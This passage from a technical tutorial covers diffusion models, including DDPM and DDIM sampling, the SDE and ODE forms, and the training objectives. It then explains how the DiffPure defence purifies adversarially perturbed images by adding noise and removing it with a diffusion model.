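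This is x̂_0 with the true score in place of the network's. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as the average over all plausible clean signals. No other estimate has a lower expected squared error. The formula also applies to data other than images. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) uses it to predict a clean trajectory from a noisy one in a single step.

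For a finite set of training images, the average can be written explicitly. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the ideal score for such a set as a weighted sum over the images, where each weight is the probability that x_t came from that image. The ideal x̂_0 is the average of the training images with the same weights. A network that matched this ideal perfectly could only reproduce its training set, so a useful model has to depart from it and generalise.

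### An example with two data points

Let x_0 be a single number, equal to −1 or +1 with probability one half each. Given x_t, the log-odds of +1 against −1 are

$$\frac{(x_t+\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})^2-(x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}=\frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The average of x_0 is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

$$\mathbb E[x_0\mid x_t]=\tanh\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\right).$$

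The function tanh runs from −1 to +1 and is steepest at zero. On the linear schedule it gives these estimates:

| Noisy value x_t | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

At step 100, the prior pulls almost any input onto the nearer data point. At step 500, the noise has hidden which point the input came from, and the estimate stays near zero, a value that never occurs in the data. With photographs, the same averaging produces a blur. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) notes more generally that this mean is a single estimate and does not describe the range of plausible clean images. The model has to take many steps to get one definite image from heavy noise.

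Suppose an attacker moves a data point from +1 to 0.8. If no random noise were added, step 100 would shrink the value to 0.76, and the estimate would equal 1 to five decimal places, removing the perturbation. But random noise can carry the value past zero, which moves the estimate to the wrong data point. At step 100 this happens 0.16% of the time for a clean +1 and 0.9% of the time for the attacked value. At step 250 it happens 15% and 20% of the time, so extra noise can do more harm than the attack.

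Images are much safer than single numbers in this respect. If the data are two images, μ and −μ, the estimate is μ tanh(√ᾱ_t ⟨μ, x_t⟩/(1−ᾱ_t)), where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Only the part of the input along μ affects the estimate, so a perturbation at right angles to μ has no effect. If the two images differ by 0.5 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values, with pixels in [-1,1], half the distance between them is 13.9, or about 41 standard deviations of the noise at step 100. An attacker who changes every value by the full 16/255 in the worst direction reduces this to about 30 standard deviations. Real images are not two isolated points, however, and neighbouring classes can be much closer together.

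The tanh is also more general than the example. *Score Shocks* (2026) splits any dataset into two groups and shows that the score of the noisy data is exactly

$$s=\bar s+\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{\phi}{2}\right)\nabla\phi,$$

where s̄ is the plain average of the two groups' scores and φ is the log-ratio of their densities at that point. Every boundary between two groups therefore has this kind of switch. Its position and sharpness depend on the data.

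*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) follows the same two-point dataset through the reverse process. At first, the deterministic part of the motion has one resting point, at zero. This later splits into two, which move out to the data points, and each sample settles near one of them. Solving the paper's equation for the resting points gives a split at ᾱ_t = √2 − 1, or about step 290 of the linear schedule. A purifier that starts at step 100 in this example begins well after the split, so it mostly moves the input closer to the data point it is already near.

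### The sampling algorithm

To generate an image, Ho and colleagues run the following procedure:

1. Draw x_T from standard Gaussian noise.
2. For t = T, T−1, …, 1, repeat steps 3 and 4.
3. Draw fresh noise z from a standard Gaussian, or set z = 0 if t = 1.
4. Set x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ̂_t z, where σ̂_t² is the chosen variance of the reverse step.
5. Return x_0.

A purifier instead starts from a copy of the input noised to the purification step t* and runs the reverse process from there. Each step takes one network call, so starting at step 100 takes 100 calls rather than 1,000.

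In line 4, the network estimates all the noise in x_t, but the update subtracts only the fraction β_t/(1−ᾱ_t) of it, which is 2% at step 100. The network then makes a new estimate from the slightly cleaner image. Because each step is small, later estimates can correct earlier ones.

Each reverse step adds fresh noise to the mean of a probability distribution, because always moving to the mean would leave too little variation in x_{t−1}. With a perfect noise prediction at step 100, the subtraction cuts the variance of the noise by about 4%, and the fresh draw puts about half of that back. Over many steps, new random noise replaces much of the old. At t = 1 the algorithm returns the mean, because no later step could remove the noise added by a fresh draw.

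Ho and colleagues tracked x̂_0 during generation and found that large-scale features appear first and details last. They also froze x_t at various steps and drew several completions from each. When t was small, the completions differed only in fine details. This is useful for defence because a small adversarial perturbation is usually among those details.

### Two fixed choices of variance

Ho and colleagues considered setting the variance σ̂_t² to either β_t or β̃_t. Each choice is optimal for one extreme case. If the dataset is a single point, x_0 is always known and the exact reverse step has variance β̃_t. If the data are standard Gaussian noise, the forward process never changes their distribution, so running the chain backwards is statistically the same as running it forwards, and each step has variance β_t.

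Everything else lies between these extremes, at least on average for data with unit variance in each coordinate. The total variance of the true reverse step is

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=\tilde\beta_t+\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}\beta_t^2}{(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(x_0\mid x_t),$$

where the second term is the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. It vanishes for a single data point. For Gaussian data, Var(x_0 | x_t) = 1−ᾱ_t and the sum comes to exactly β_t. Turner and colleagues accordingly describe β_t as generally too large and β̃_t as too small. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had derived the corresponding upper and lower bounds in terms of entropy.

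With 1,000 steps, the two variances, β_t and β̃_t, are nearly equal for most of the chain. On the linear schedule, β̃_t is 98% of β_t at step 100 and 85% at step 10, then falls to 45% at step 2 and zero at step 1. Nichol and Dhariwal point out that the two differ noticeably only at the steps where the model handles imperceptible details, and they later let the network learn a variance between them.

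### DDIM: a deterministic sampler

Generation in 1,000 steps is slow. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, report that a DDPM took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 images of 32×32 pixels on one graphics card, while a GAN needed less than a minute. They observed that the usual DDPM training loss depends on how noisy x_t is relative to x_0, and not on the path between them. One trained network can therefore serve a whole family of samplers:

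$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\hat\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\hat\sigma_t z.$$

The formula estimates the clean image and then noises it again to the level of step t−1, partly with the noise the network predicted and partly with newly sampled noise. Setting σ̂_t² = β̃_t recovers the DDPM. Setting σ̂_t² = 0 removes the newly sampled noise, which gives the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM). Any earlier step can replace t−1, so a purifier can go from step 100 to a clean image in ten jumps of ten steps each.

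Song, Meng and Ermon compared the samplers on CIFAR-10 with the same trained network, and measured these FID scores:

| Sampler | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, no fresh noise | 13.36 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| DDPM with variance β̃_t | 41.07 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| DDPM with variance β_t | 367.43 | 32.72 | 9.99 | 3.17 |

The larger variance gives better results with all 1,000 steps but performs very poorly with ten. When there are only ten steps, each one is a long jump that behaves like a step with a large β_t. The two variances are far apart for such steps, and the larger one leaves visible noise in the image. Ho and colleagues reported that the two choices gave similar results, but the difference at 1,000 steps qualifies that finding.

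DDIM's output depends only on its starting x_t. Song, Meng and Ermon found that the same starting noise gave images with similar high-level features whether they used 20 steps or 1,000. They also ran the process in the opposite direction to turn test images into noise-like codes, then reconstructed the images from those codes. With 1,000 steps each way, the mean squared error per colour value was about 0.0001 for pixels in [0,1]. This round trip would be useless for purification because it would tend to restore the perturbation along with the image. A purifier that uses DDIM for the reverse process therefore still needs the random noise added in the forward process.

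### The continuous-time form

The number of steps is a computational choice, and much of the theory is simpler without it. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, let the steps become infinitely small. Since √(1−β) is close to 1−β/2 for small β, the forward process becomes the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

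$$dx=-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x\,dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\;dw,$$

where β(t) is now a rate and dw is an infinitesimal Gaussian increment with variance dt. The first term shrinks the image and the second adds noise. Brian Anderson proved in 1982 that the reversal of such a process is another SDE:

$$dx=\Big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x-\beta(t)\,\nabla\log q_t(x)\Big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\;d\bar w.$$

Time runs backwards in this equation, so dt is negative. The term dw̄ is noise for the reversed process, and q_t is the density of the noisy data at time t. As in the discrete case, only the score is unknown. DDPM sampling is one way to solve this equation numerically. In Nie and colleagues' formulation, DiffPure runs the forward SDE to a chosen time and then solves the reverse SDE from there.

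A deterministic process passes through the same distributions at every time. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues call its equation the probability flow ordinary differential equation (ODE):

$$dx=\Big[-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,x-\tfrac12\beta(t)\,\nabla\log q_t(x)\Big]dt.$$

The score has half the weight in the ODE that it has in the SDE because the ODE adds no fresh noise to counteract. Both produce the same distribution of images at each moment, but a given starting point leads to a single image under the ODE and a range of images under the SDE. DDIM follows an equivalent ODE and differs from a direct numerical solution only in how it spaces its steps, which matters when there are few of them.

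The random and deterministic samplers perform similarly when run for the full number of steps. With 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, one DDPM network reached an FID of 3.24 with the standard random sampler and 3.59 with the deterministic ODE. The ODE also works with general-purpose solvers that adapt their step size, and Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used these to cut the number of network calls by over 90% without visible loss of quality. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that many samplers give up some accuracy for speed in this way.

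### Exact reversal in discrete time

Anderson's theorem covers infinitely small steps, but a computer takes finite ones. Mo and colleagues warn that even a well-behaved SDE can diverge under a standard numerical scheme, and they ask when the discrete chain has an exact reversal of its own. By "exact" they mean that a backward noise sequence reproduces the forward path through a one-to-one mapping. The backward noise must be independent from step to step and of the noisier images that the reversal has already passed through.

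Mo and colleagues construct the noise for the reverse process by assuming that x_0 is known and the forward noise is Gaussian. Given x_t and x_0, the noise that the forward process added at step t has a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. They replace that noise with its percentile in this distribution. The percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x_t and x_0 are, so it is independent of both, and a standard transformation turns it into Gaussian noise z. Solving the forward equation for x_{t−1} then gives x_{t−1} = μ̃_t(x_t, x_0) + √β̃_t z. At the last step, x_1 and x_0 determine the forward noise completely, so no random noise is added.

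This is the DDPM update with the true x_0 in place of x̂_0. The result supports using β̃_t as the variance and explains why the final step has no noise. It does not guarantee that generated or purified images are correct, because it assumes x_0 is already known, in which case there would be nothing to restore. Mo and colleagues leave open how the error x̂_0 − x_0 affects the result. In purification, that error has an additional source, because the noisy input comes from an attacked image and the network was trained only on clean images with noise added.

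## Training objectives: variational, simplified and hybrid

Ho and colleagues derived the training loss for the noise predictor ε_θ from the variational bound, then dropped the weights on the bound's terms because this produced much better images. Nichol and Dhariwal later added the bound back with a small weight so that the network could also learn the variances of the reverse steps.

### Splitting the bound into steps

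The variational bound compares the probability of a whole noisy path under the forward process with its probability under the model. To break it into single steps, apply Bayes' rule to every forward step after the first, with x_0 known:

$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)\,\frac{q(x_t\mid x_0)}{q(x_{t-1}\mid x_0)}.$$

In the product over all steps, the fractions cancel between neighbours and leave only q(x_T | x_0). The bound becomes

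$$\mathbb E_q\Big[\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big)}_{L_T}+\sum_{t=2}^{T}\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)}_{L_{t-1}}\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1)}_{L_0}\Big].$$

L_T measures how far the last noisy image is from pure noise. It depends only on the variance schedule, so training can ignore it. Each L_{t−1} compares the learned reverse step with the exact reverse step for a known clean image.

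L_0 is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the exact pixel values given x_1. Pixels take 256 discrete levels, spaced 2/255 apart on the [-1,1] scale, so Ho and colleagues integrate the model's last Gaussian over a bin of that width around the true value. The two outermost bins extend to infinity. With this choice, the full bound is the number of bits that a lossless compressor built on the model would use to encode the image. Papers divide this by the number of colour values and report the result in bits per dimension, which is 8 for an uncompressed image.

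The split also makes training less noisy, because the KL divergence between two Gaussians has an exact formula and can be computed without sampling x_{t−1}. Turner and colleagues describe the effect as training on infinitely many noisy copies.

### From the bound to an error in the noise

Suppose that the reverse step has a fixed variance σ̂_t². Then L_{t−1} is the squared distance between the two means divided by 2σ̂_t², plus a constant. The exact mean μ̃_t has the same form as the model's mean μ_θ, with the true noise ε in place of ε_θ. Subtracting one from the other removes x_t, so only the error in the noise remains:

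$$L_{t-1}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\beta_t^2}{2\hat\sigma_t^2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\right]+\text{constant}.$$

The same weight applies at t = 1 if a plain Gaussian density replaces the integral in L_0. With σ̂_t² = β_t on the linear schedule, it takes these values:

| Step t | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 350 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the bound | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

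An error at step 1 adds about fifty times as much to the loss as an equal error at step 100. The first ten steps, where the noise is barely visible, account for about a sixth of the total weight.

### The simplified objective

Ho and colleagues dropped the weight altogether:

$$L_{\text{simple}}=\mathbb E_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\Big[\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2\Big],$$

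with t uniform between 1 and T. The first ten steps now carry 1% of the weight. Ho and colleagues argue that this frees the network to concentrate on harder denoising tasks at larger t. The target also has unit variance at every step, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* points out, so the network never has to adjust to targets of different sizes.

The training loop is short:

1. Take a clean image x_0 from the training set.
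2. Draw a step t uniformly from 1 to T.
3. Draw Gaussian noise ε.
4. Compute x_t from x_0 and ε with the closed form.
5. Change the weights θ by one gradient step on ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², and start again.

Training needs only one random step per image because the gradient at that step equals, on average, the gradient of the loss over all steps. Turner and colleagues add that sharing one network across steps speeds up learning, since removing noise at step 100 is nearly the same problem as removing it at step 101.

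They also think the variational bound is the wrong way to explain the method. They describe a DDPM as a series of ordinary regression problems in which the weight on each noise level is a free choice. They argue that the bound obscures this and suggests generalisations that work badly in practice. The results of Ho and colleagues give this view some support, because the best images came from a loss that departs from the bound.

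### What dropping the weights did on CIFAR-10

Ho and colleagues trained networks to predict either the noise or the exact reverse mean μ̃_t, and compared the FID of the generated images:

| Network predicts | Loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse mean | Bound, learned variances | 23.69 |
| Reverse mean | Bound, fixed variances | 13.22 |
| Reverse mean | Unweighted squared error | Unstable |
| Noise | Bound, learned variances | Unstable |
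| Noise | Bound, fixed variances | 13.51 |
| Noise | L_simple | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise brought no benefit while the bound was the loss. The improvement came from combining noise prediction with equal weights.

Training on the variational bound still gave the better likelihood score, at 3.70 bits per dimension on test images against 3.75 for L_simple. Likelihood and image quality rank the two objectives differently because likelihood counts details that nobody can see. For the model with the best images, L_0 was 1.97 bits per dimension, more than half of the total. Those bits correct a root mean square error of 0.95 on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about one level. Training on the bound therefore uses much of the network's capacity on differences of that size.

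### Learning the variances

L_simple does not depend on σ̂_t², so it provides no gradient for learning the variance. Fixed variances are good enough for image quality, but Nichol and Dhariwal wanted better likelihoods. Most of the variational bound comes from the first few steps, where the choice between β_t and β̃_t matters most.

The sensible range is so narrow at most steps that a network would struggle to predict the variance directly. Nichol and Dhariwal have it output a number v for each colour value and interpolate between the two extremes on a log scale:

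$$\hat\sigma_t^2=\exp\big(v\log\beta_t+(1-v)\log\tilde\beta_t\big).$$

At step 2 of the linear schedule, for example, β̃_t is 45% of β_t, and v = 0.5 gives a variance of 67% of β_t. They did not restrict v to between 0 and 1, but the network never left that range.

To train v, they added a small multiple of the variational bound, which they call L_vlb:

$$L_{\text{hybrid}}=L_{\text{simple}}+\lambda L_{\text{vlb}},\qquad\lambda=0.001.$$

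The small λ keeps the bound from overwhelming L_simple. A stop-gradient on the mean serves the same purpose. The training code treats μ_θ as a constant when it differentiates the bound, so L_simple trains the mean and the bound trains only the variance.

The value that v should reach follows from the KL formula. For one colour value with model variance s,

$$L_{t-1}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{s}{\tilde\beta_t}+\frac{\tilde\beta_t+(\tilde\mu_t-\mu_\theta)^2}{s}-1\right],$$

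and setting the derivative to zero gives s = β̃_t + E[(μ̃_t − μ_θ)²]. The best variance is the variance of the exact step plus the mean squared error of the predicted mean. If the network predicts the noise as well as anything can, that error reflects only the uncertainty about x_0, and s equals the variance of the true reverse step.

### The hybrid objective on ImageNet

Nichol and Dhariwal compared the losses on 64×64 ImageNet, using 4,000 diffusion steps:

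| Schedule | Loss | Training iterations | Bits per dimension | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | L_simple | 200,000 | 3.77 | 31.3 |
| Linear | L_hybrid | 200,000 | 3.66 | 32.2 |
| Cosine | L_simple | 200,000 | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| Cosine | L_hybrid | 200,000 | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| Cosine | L_vlb | 200,000 | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| Cosine | L_hybrid | 1,500,000 | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| Cosine | L_vlb | 1,500,000 | 3.53 | 40.1 |

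The hybrid loss improves the likelihood but worsens FID by about one point. The full bound improves the likelihood further but doubles the FID, and longer training does not eliminate the difference in FID. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 with the cosine schedule, where FID was 3.05 with L_simple, 3.19 with L_hybrid and 11.47 with L_vlb.

Learning the variances slightly worsens FID, but it lets the model generate good images in as few as 50 steps instead of thousands. A purifier could also benefit from needing fewer steps.

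Obtaining the L_vlb figures required an extra technique. Without it, training directly on the bound gave worse likelihoods than training on the hybrid loss, even on the training set. Nichol and Dhariwal suspected that the bound's gradients were noisier, and confirmed this by measuring the gradient noise of both losses. The terms of the bound differ greatly in size, so sampling t uniformly usually gives a small loss and occasionally a huge one.

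Nichol and Dhariwal used importance sampling to reduce the noise in training on the variational bound. They drew step t with a probability p_t proportional to √E[L_t²] and divided the loss by p_t, which leaves the average unchanged. Since E[L_t²] is unknown and changes during training, they estimated it from the last ten losses for each t, and drew t uniformly until every t had ten. This made training on the bound much less noisy, but it did not help with L_hybrid, whose gradients were already less noisy.

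### Every loss is a choice of noise levels

Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, put these losses into one formula. (The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is the variational bound with its sign reversed.) Let u be the logarithm of the SNR. In continuous time, every common diffusion loss has the form

$$L_w=\frac12\int w(u)\;\mathbb E\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\,du,$$

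and the losses differ only in the weight w(u). The variational bound has w = 1. The discrete weights agree with this: when β_t is small, u falls by about β_t/(1−ᾱ_t) at step t, which is twice the step's weight in the bound.

For L_simple, w(u) is the density of noise levels under the schedule, so changing the schedule also changes the loss. With the cosine schedule, w(u) is proportional to 1/cosh(u/2), which peaks where signal and noise are equally strong.

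Kingma and Gao proved that if the weight w never decreases as the noise grows, the loss is equivalent to a variational bound on images with added Gaussian noise, averaged over a range of noise levels. L_simple with the cosine schedule fails this condition because its weight falls at heavy noise. On 64×64 ImageNet, replacing that weight with a sigmoid that satisfies the condition improved FID from 1.85 to 1.68. Satisfying the condition does not guarantee an improvement, however, since another sigmoid, shifted further towards light noise, gave an FID of 1.94.

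A second way to compare losses is to convert them into errors in the denoised estimate x̂_0. An error in x̂_0 is σ_t times the error in the noise, so L_simple equals the squared error in the clean image multiplied by the SNR. On the linear schedule, the SNR is 8.7 at step 100 and 0.09 at step 500. So although L_simple weights noise errors equally at all steps, it weights clean-image errors much more heavily at the light noise levels that a purifier uses.

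*Training Flow Matching* (Gagneux, Martin et al., 2026) gives a statistical reason for this weighting. When regression targets differ in uncertainty, maximum likelihood weights each squared error by the inverse of the target's variance. For Gaussian data of variance τ², the variance of x_0 given x_t is 1/(1/τ² + SNR), so the ideal weight is 1/τ² + SNR. At light noise, this is almost exactly the weighting of L_simple.

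Their experiments support this. They trained U-Nets, convolutional networks that process an image at several resolutions, on CIFAR-10 and changed only the loss weighting. The SNR weighting gave an FID of 3.71, while weighting all clean-image errors equally gave 10.29. A weighting from classical image denoising, which covers noise levels uniformly in σ, gave 116.18.

### What the network should predict

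The noise, the clean image and mixtures of the two are interchangeable as prediction targets in theory, but in practice one may be easier for a network to learn than another. Much recent work uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion in which the noisy image is t x_0 + (1−t)ε, with t running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The network is usually trained to predict the velocity, x_0 − ε.

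Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, argue for predicting the clean image. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, whereas noise fills the whole space, so a network of limited width can represent the images but has to discard some of the noise. They tested this with a transformer that cuts each image into square patches and processes each patch as one vector. On 256×256 ImageNet with 16×16 patches, FID was 8.62 for clean-image prediction, 96.53 for velocity and 372.38 for noise. Changing the loss weights did not fix the poor results for the other two targets. On 64×64 images with 4×4 patches, the scores were nearly equal, at 3.55, 3.46 and 3.63 in the same order.

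Kim (2026), in *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models*, proved this argument as a theorem. If the first layer linearly compresses a D-dimensional input to m dimensions, the rest of the network receives no information about the noise in the other D−m dimensions, so the squared error in predicting the noise is at least D−m. In one of Kim's transformers, which compressed patches of 768 values to 128, this minimum is 0.833 per value, and the measured error was 0.834. The limit doesn't apply to U-Nets, because they have direct connections from input to output.

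Image size alone does not seem to be the cause. Gagneux and colleagues found that velocity prediction still beat clean-image prediction when they trained a U-Net on 128×128 faces. With transformers on CIFAR-10, velocity prediction did better for small patches but failed for the largest, with an FID of 322 against 79 for clean-image prediction. Clean-image prediction also did better with a small training set, even with a U-Net. *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, with the dimension held at 256, changing the strength of the noise relative to the data strongly affected which target did better.

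In *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the network learn its own prediction target, a mixture of clean image and velocity for each principal direction of the data. Larger networks moved towards velocity, consistent with the capacity argument. The gain on 256×256 ImageNet was negligible, with an FID of 1.81 instead of 1.82, but the method avoids a computationally demanding search for the best mixture. *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026) compared the two targets on compressed representations of images instead of pixels. Clean prediction did better on one quality score at both model sizes, but velocity did better on the other score for the larger model.

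Nearly all these comparisons rank targets by the quality of generated images. Gagneux and colleagues also measured how accurately each network denoises, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with the SNR weighting. The noise levels σ are for pixels in [-1,1], and the noise level at step 100, 0.34, lies between those in the table.

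| Network predicts | FID | PSNR at σ = 0.67 | PSNR at σ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 3.71 | 23.54 | 33.05 |
| Clean image | 4.60 | 23.52 | 32.99 |
| Noise | 7.15 | 23.54 | 33.05 |

At these noise levels, the prediction target makes almost no difference to denoising accuracy. On 64×64 faces, the noise predictor generated useless images, with an FID of 681 compared with 3.97 for the velocity network, yet it denoised slightly more accurately at σ = 0.11. It was less accurate only under heavy noise, where converting predicted noise into a clean image magnifies every error.

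Kim's results with U-Nets on CIFAR-10 support the same conclusion. Across all nine combinations of target and loss, the denoising errors were within 1% of one another, while FID ranged from 1.12 to 25.49. Noise prediction with the plain noise loss had the worst FID, although Ho and colleagues had obtained 3.17 from the same pairing with a different sampler and distribution of noise levels. A purifier that starts from light noise avoids the noise levels where noise prediction is weakest, so the case against noise prediction in image generation applies only weakly to purification with a U-Net.

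### A denoiser that has never seen an attack

Training with L_simple produces a least-squares denoiser for every noise level on the schedule. About 10% of the training draws fall in the first 100 steps of the linear schedule, while about 20% fall in the same range of noise on the cosine schedule.

Every training input is a clean image plus Gaussian noise. An attacked image x_0 + δ, noised to step t, can also take this form:

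$$\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\left(\epsilon+\frac{\delta}{\sigma_t}\right).$$

The perturbation acts as a shift in the noise. For the usual ℓ∞ attack, the shift in each colour value at step 100 is well within the range of noise used in training. If the network predicts the shift as part of the noise, denoising removes the attack too.

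The DDPM training loss does not require the network to remove an adversarial perturbation δ. The noise used in training is independent of the image and has no preferred direction, whereas an attacker chooses δ for a particular image and can exploit the network's errors. The loss also contains no class labels, so an error that turns a cat into a dog adds no more to it than an equally large error in the background. A standard DDPM has a low average error on Gaussian noise, but this does not bound its error on an input found by an attacker. For these reasons, some later purifiers retrain on adversarial inputs.

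## Purifying an adversarial image by adding noise and removing it

DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues, adds a moderate amount of noise to every input, removes the noise with the reverse process, and passes the result to an existing classifier. They present it as the first defence to purify images with the forward and reverse processes of a pre-trained diffusion model. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time. DiffPure also resembles SDEdit, a 2021 image-editing method.

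### The algorithm

For an input x_a, which may or may not be adversarial, DiffPure works as follows:

1. Scale the pixels to [-1,1] and draw Gaussian noise ε.
2. Jump to the purification step t* with the closed form, x_{t*} = √ᾱ_{t*} x_a + √(1−ᾱ_{t*}) ε.
3. Run the reverse process from t* down to 0, with fresh noise along the way. Call the result x̃.
4. Classify x̃ and return the label.

Nie and colleagues use the continuous-time form, in which t runs from 0 to 1, so their t* = 0.1 corresponds to step 100 of 1,000. They solve the reverse SDE in increments of 0.001, and reducing these to 0.0001 barely changed the robust accuracy. They used published pretrained diffusion models for all three datasets.

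DiffPure purifies every image and does not try to detect attacks, so any damage that purification does to a picture also lowers accuracy when there is no attacker. The main setting a defender has to choose is t*, and Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about it.

### Why noise brings clean and attacked images together

Let p_t be the distribution of clean images noised to time t, and q_t the distribution of adversarial images noised to the same time. The first theorem is

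$$\frac{d}{dt}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)=-\frac{\beta(t)}{2}\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_t}\big\|\nabla\log p_t(x)-\nabla\log q_t(x)\big\|^2\le 0.$$

The KL divergence between the two distributions never rises, and it falls as long as their scores differ. Both distributions end up close to pure noise, so a defender can make the divergence small by adding enough noise. The proof differentiates the divergence, substitutes the equation for how a density changes under the forward SDE, and integrates by parts.

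Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRID*, prove the same result for the discrete steps of a DDPM. Their argument looks at x_t and x_{t+1} together and splits the divergence between the two joint distributions in two ways:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\|q_t)+0=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{t+1}\|q_{t+1})+\mathbb E\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_t|x_{t+1})\,\|\,q(x_t|x_{t+1})\big).$$

The zero on the left is the divergence between the two forward steps, which are identical. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the divergence at step t+1 cannot exceed the divergence at step t.

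Neither proof relies on q_t coming from adversarial images, so the theorem also holds for pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, whose noised distributions converge. The theorem shows that adding noise makes two distributions more alike, but not that the noise obscures an attack before it obscures the content of the picture.

### A bound on the distance from the clean image

The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̃ can be from the clean image x_0. Let δ be the adversarial perturbation and d the number of colour values, and suppose that the estimated score never has a length above C_s/2. Then, with probability at least 1−η,

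$$\|\tilde x-x_0\|\le\|\delta\|+\sigma_{t^*}C_\eta+\gamma\,C_s,$$

$$C_\eta=\sqrt{2d+4\sqrt{d\log(1/\eta)}+4\log(1/\eta)},\qquad\gamma=-\tfrac12\log\bar\alpha_{t^*}.$$

To prove it, Nie and colleagues first remove the score from the reverse SDE. The remaining equation has an exact solution, x_0 + δ + σ_{t*}(ε_1 + ε_2), where ε_1 is the noise from the forward process and ε_2 the noise from the reverse process. The length of the combined noise is close to σ_{t*}√(2d), and C_η adds a margin for bad luck. The score can then move the image by at most about γC_s. (Strictly, the last term should be (e^γ − 1)C_s, because the reverse SDE also magnifies the score's contribution. At step 100 this makes the term about 3% larger.)

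The last two terms are zero at t* = 0 and grow with t*, so the theorem supports keeping t* small. But the bound is pessimistic because the proof counts the score, which is meant to remove the noise, as a further source of error. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that the bound is always larger than ‖δ‖, so it can never show that purification brings an image closer to the clean one. Liu and Wei (2025) found in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* that purification usually does not bring the image closer.

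Zollicoffer and colleagues add that the average error is at least the smallest error any denoiser could achieve at that signal-to-noise ratio, minus ‖δ‖. Adding more noise therefore eventually damages the image, however good the network is. Their formula for the smallest error applies to signals that take only the values −1 and +1, so for photographs it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

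### The theorems in numbers

The earlier worked example compared a clean CIFAR-10 image with a copy in which every pixel value was changed by 8/255, with pixels in [0,1]. At step 100 of the linear schedule, the KL divergence between their noised versions was about 53 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) For an attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.5 on the same pixel scale, the divergence is about 4 nats.

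Someone who knew both the clean and adversarial images and guessed which one a noised image came from would be wrong about once in seven million tries for the 8/255 attack and 7% of the time for the ℓ2 attack.

The purifier does not know the original image, so these pairwise figures overstate its chances of telling the two apart. The divergence in the theorem is between whole distributions. It has no simple formula, but it is at most the average of the pairwise divergences, because mixing many images can reduce the difference between the distributions but not increase it. Li and colleagues argue that the noised distributions often still differ noticeably, although DiffPure relies on them being close.

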